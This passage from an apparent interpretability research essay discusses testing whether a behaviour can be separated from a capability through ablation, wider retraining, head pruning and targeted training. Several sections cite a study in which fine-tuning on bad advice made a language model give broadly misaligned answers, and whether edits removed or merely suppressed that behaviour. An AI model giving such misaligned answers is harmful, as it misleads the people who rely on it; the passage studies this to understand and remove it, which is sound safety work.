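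More data can't correct every false finding, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same ablations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this can happen when a network contains several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour.

### A shared direction without inseparable weights

Researchers often find that a behaviour and a capability use the same direction in a network's internal activity, and it is tempting to infer that the same weights produce both. Suppose that one input, $x_1$, triggers the behaviour and another, $x_2$, triggers the capability:

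$$h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad \text{output} = vh$$

Removing $h$ or setting $v$ to zero eliminates both behaviours, but setting $w_1$ to zero eliminates only one of them. The two behaviours share the weight that reads the direction but not the weights that write to it, so they are easy to separate.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a gap of this kind between activity and weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had a language model with 14 billion weights read the same answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences in internal activity, and these directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. The model therefore already contained something that fine-tuning could use, as the explanation from earlier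 training predicts. Because the model had already been through instruction training, the experiment can't show at which stage the directions arose.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activity at every step. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf instead stopped the weights from changing along these directions, the rate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. The behaviour depended heavily on these directions, but they did not identify the weight changes that produced it.

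The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of weights. Removing the directions from the activity also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so this result doesn't show that the bad advice and the broad misalignment were separable.

The overlap in components between two tasks can also mislead about whether the tasks use the same computation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found groups of attention heads that barely overlapped between two tasks but did much the same job in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse possibility, in which one head responds to different facts in different tasks and later components use its output differently.

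### Retraining with more width

If a network keeps a behaviour because it has too few neurons to separate the behaviour from a capability, a wider network trained on the same data should show less of the behaviour. The comparison must use networks with about the same capability loss and several random seeds at each width.

If the behaviour weakens in a wider network, the cause is hard to identify. Even with the number of weights held fixed, as in Kong and colleagues' experiments, extra width can make accidental sharing less likely or help training find a solution that the narrower network could also have represented. It is more useful to find that the behaviour is just as strong at four times the width, because a shortage of neurons is then an unlikely cause, and rare examples or a missing penalty become better candidates.

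Researchers can also run the test by shrinking a trained network. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) trained small models with 32 heads to classify the sentiment of sentences, then cut them to 10 heads. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent on average and varied widely between runs. Further training brought it back to 81.5 per cent, and models that had only 10 heads from the start reached 82.1 per cent. So the trained network depended on heads that the task didn't require. The study chose which heads to keep and fine-tuned the pruned models using the same examples on which it measured accuracy. This probably inflates the 81.5 per cent figure, but it doesn't affect the result for models that started with 10 heads.

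This result also bears on ablation. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes an older warning that without retraining, one can't tell whether performance fell because useful information was missing or because the network was operating on unfamiliar values. Retraining lets the remaining weights adapt, but it tests whether the network can manage without the component rather than whether the network was using it.

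### Targeted training with rehearsal

The best test of whether a behaviour is inseparable from a capability is to try to remove the behaviour while keeping the capability. Researchers add examples that penalise the behaviour, keep training on examples that need the capability, and measure both losses on new examples. They keep training the capability because training on the penalty alone can damage it just through lack of practice, as Zhu and colleagues found when they trained a model on one subject after another.

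A control run should continue the original training for the same number of steps without the added examples. If the behaviour disappears there too, the original training stopped too soon. If it disappears only with the added examples, either the original data gave too little training signal against it or the new examples moved the network out of a poor local optimum. Training new networks on the original data with different seeds or schedules would help distinguish these two explanations, because some of them should avoid the behaviour if the first network was stuck in a local optimum.

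A single run that removes the behaviour and keeps the capability shows that a suitable setting of the weights exists, as Khan and colleagues' retraining of Laya did for most of its shortcut. If a run fails, such a setting may still exist, since the training may have been too short or the examples too few or too narrow. Failure is better evidence of a hard limit if it recurs across seeds, schedules and data mixtures, and if a wider network succeeds under the same conditions.

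An intervention can also appear to succeed when it has only suppressed the behaviour, which the network can still produce easily. Nadaf tested for this by editing the weights of a misaligned model, then adding the misaligned directions back into its activity in increasing amounts. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one, whereas it should have needed a larger dose if the edit had removed the behaviour. About 97 per cent of the direction recovered from the edited model lay within the space that the edit was meant to clear.

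If targeted training only suppresses the behaviour, the training loss may still be low. That is enough to answer the question of capacity, because the network then has the capability without the behaviour raising its loss on the training examples. It doesn't show whether the behaviour returns on other inputs, so the new examples should include different wordings and contexts from those used in the targeted training.
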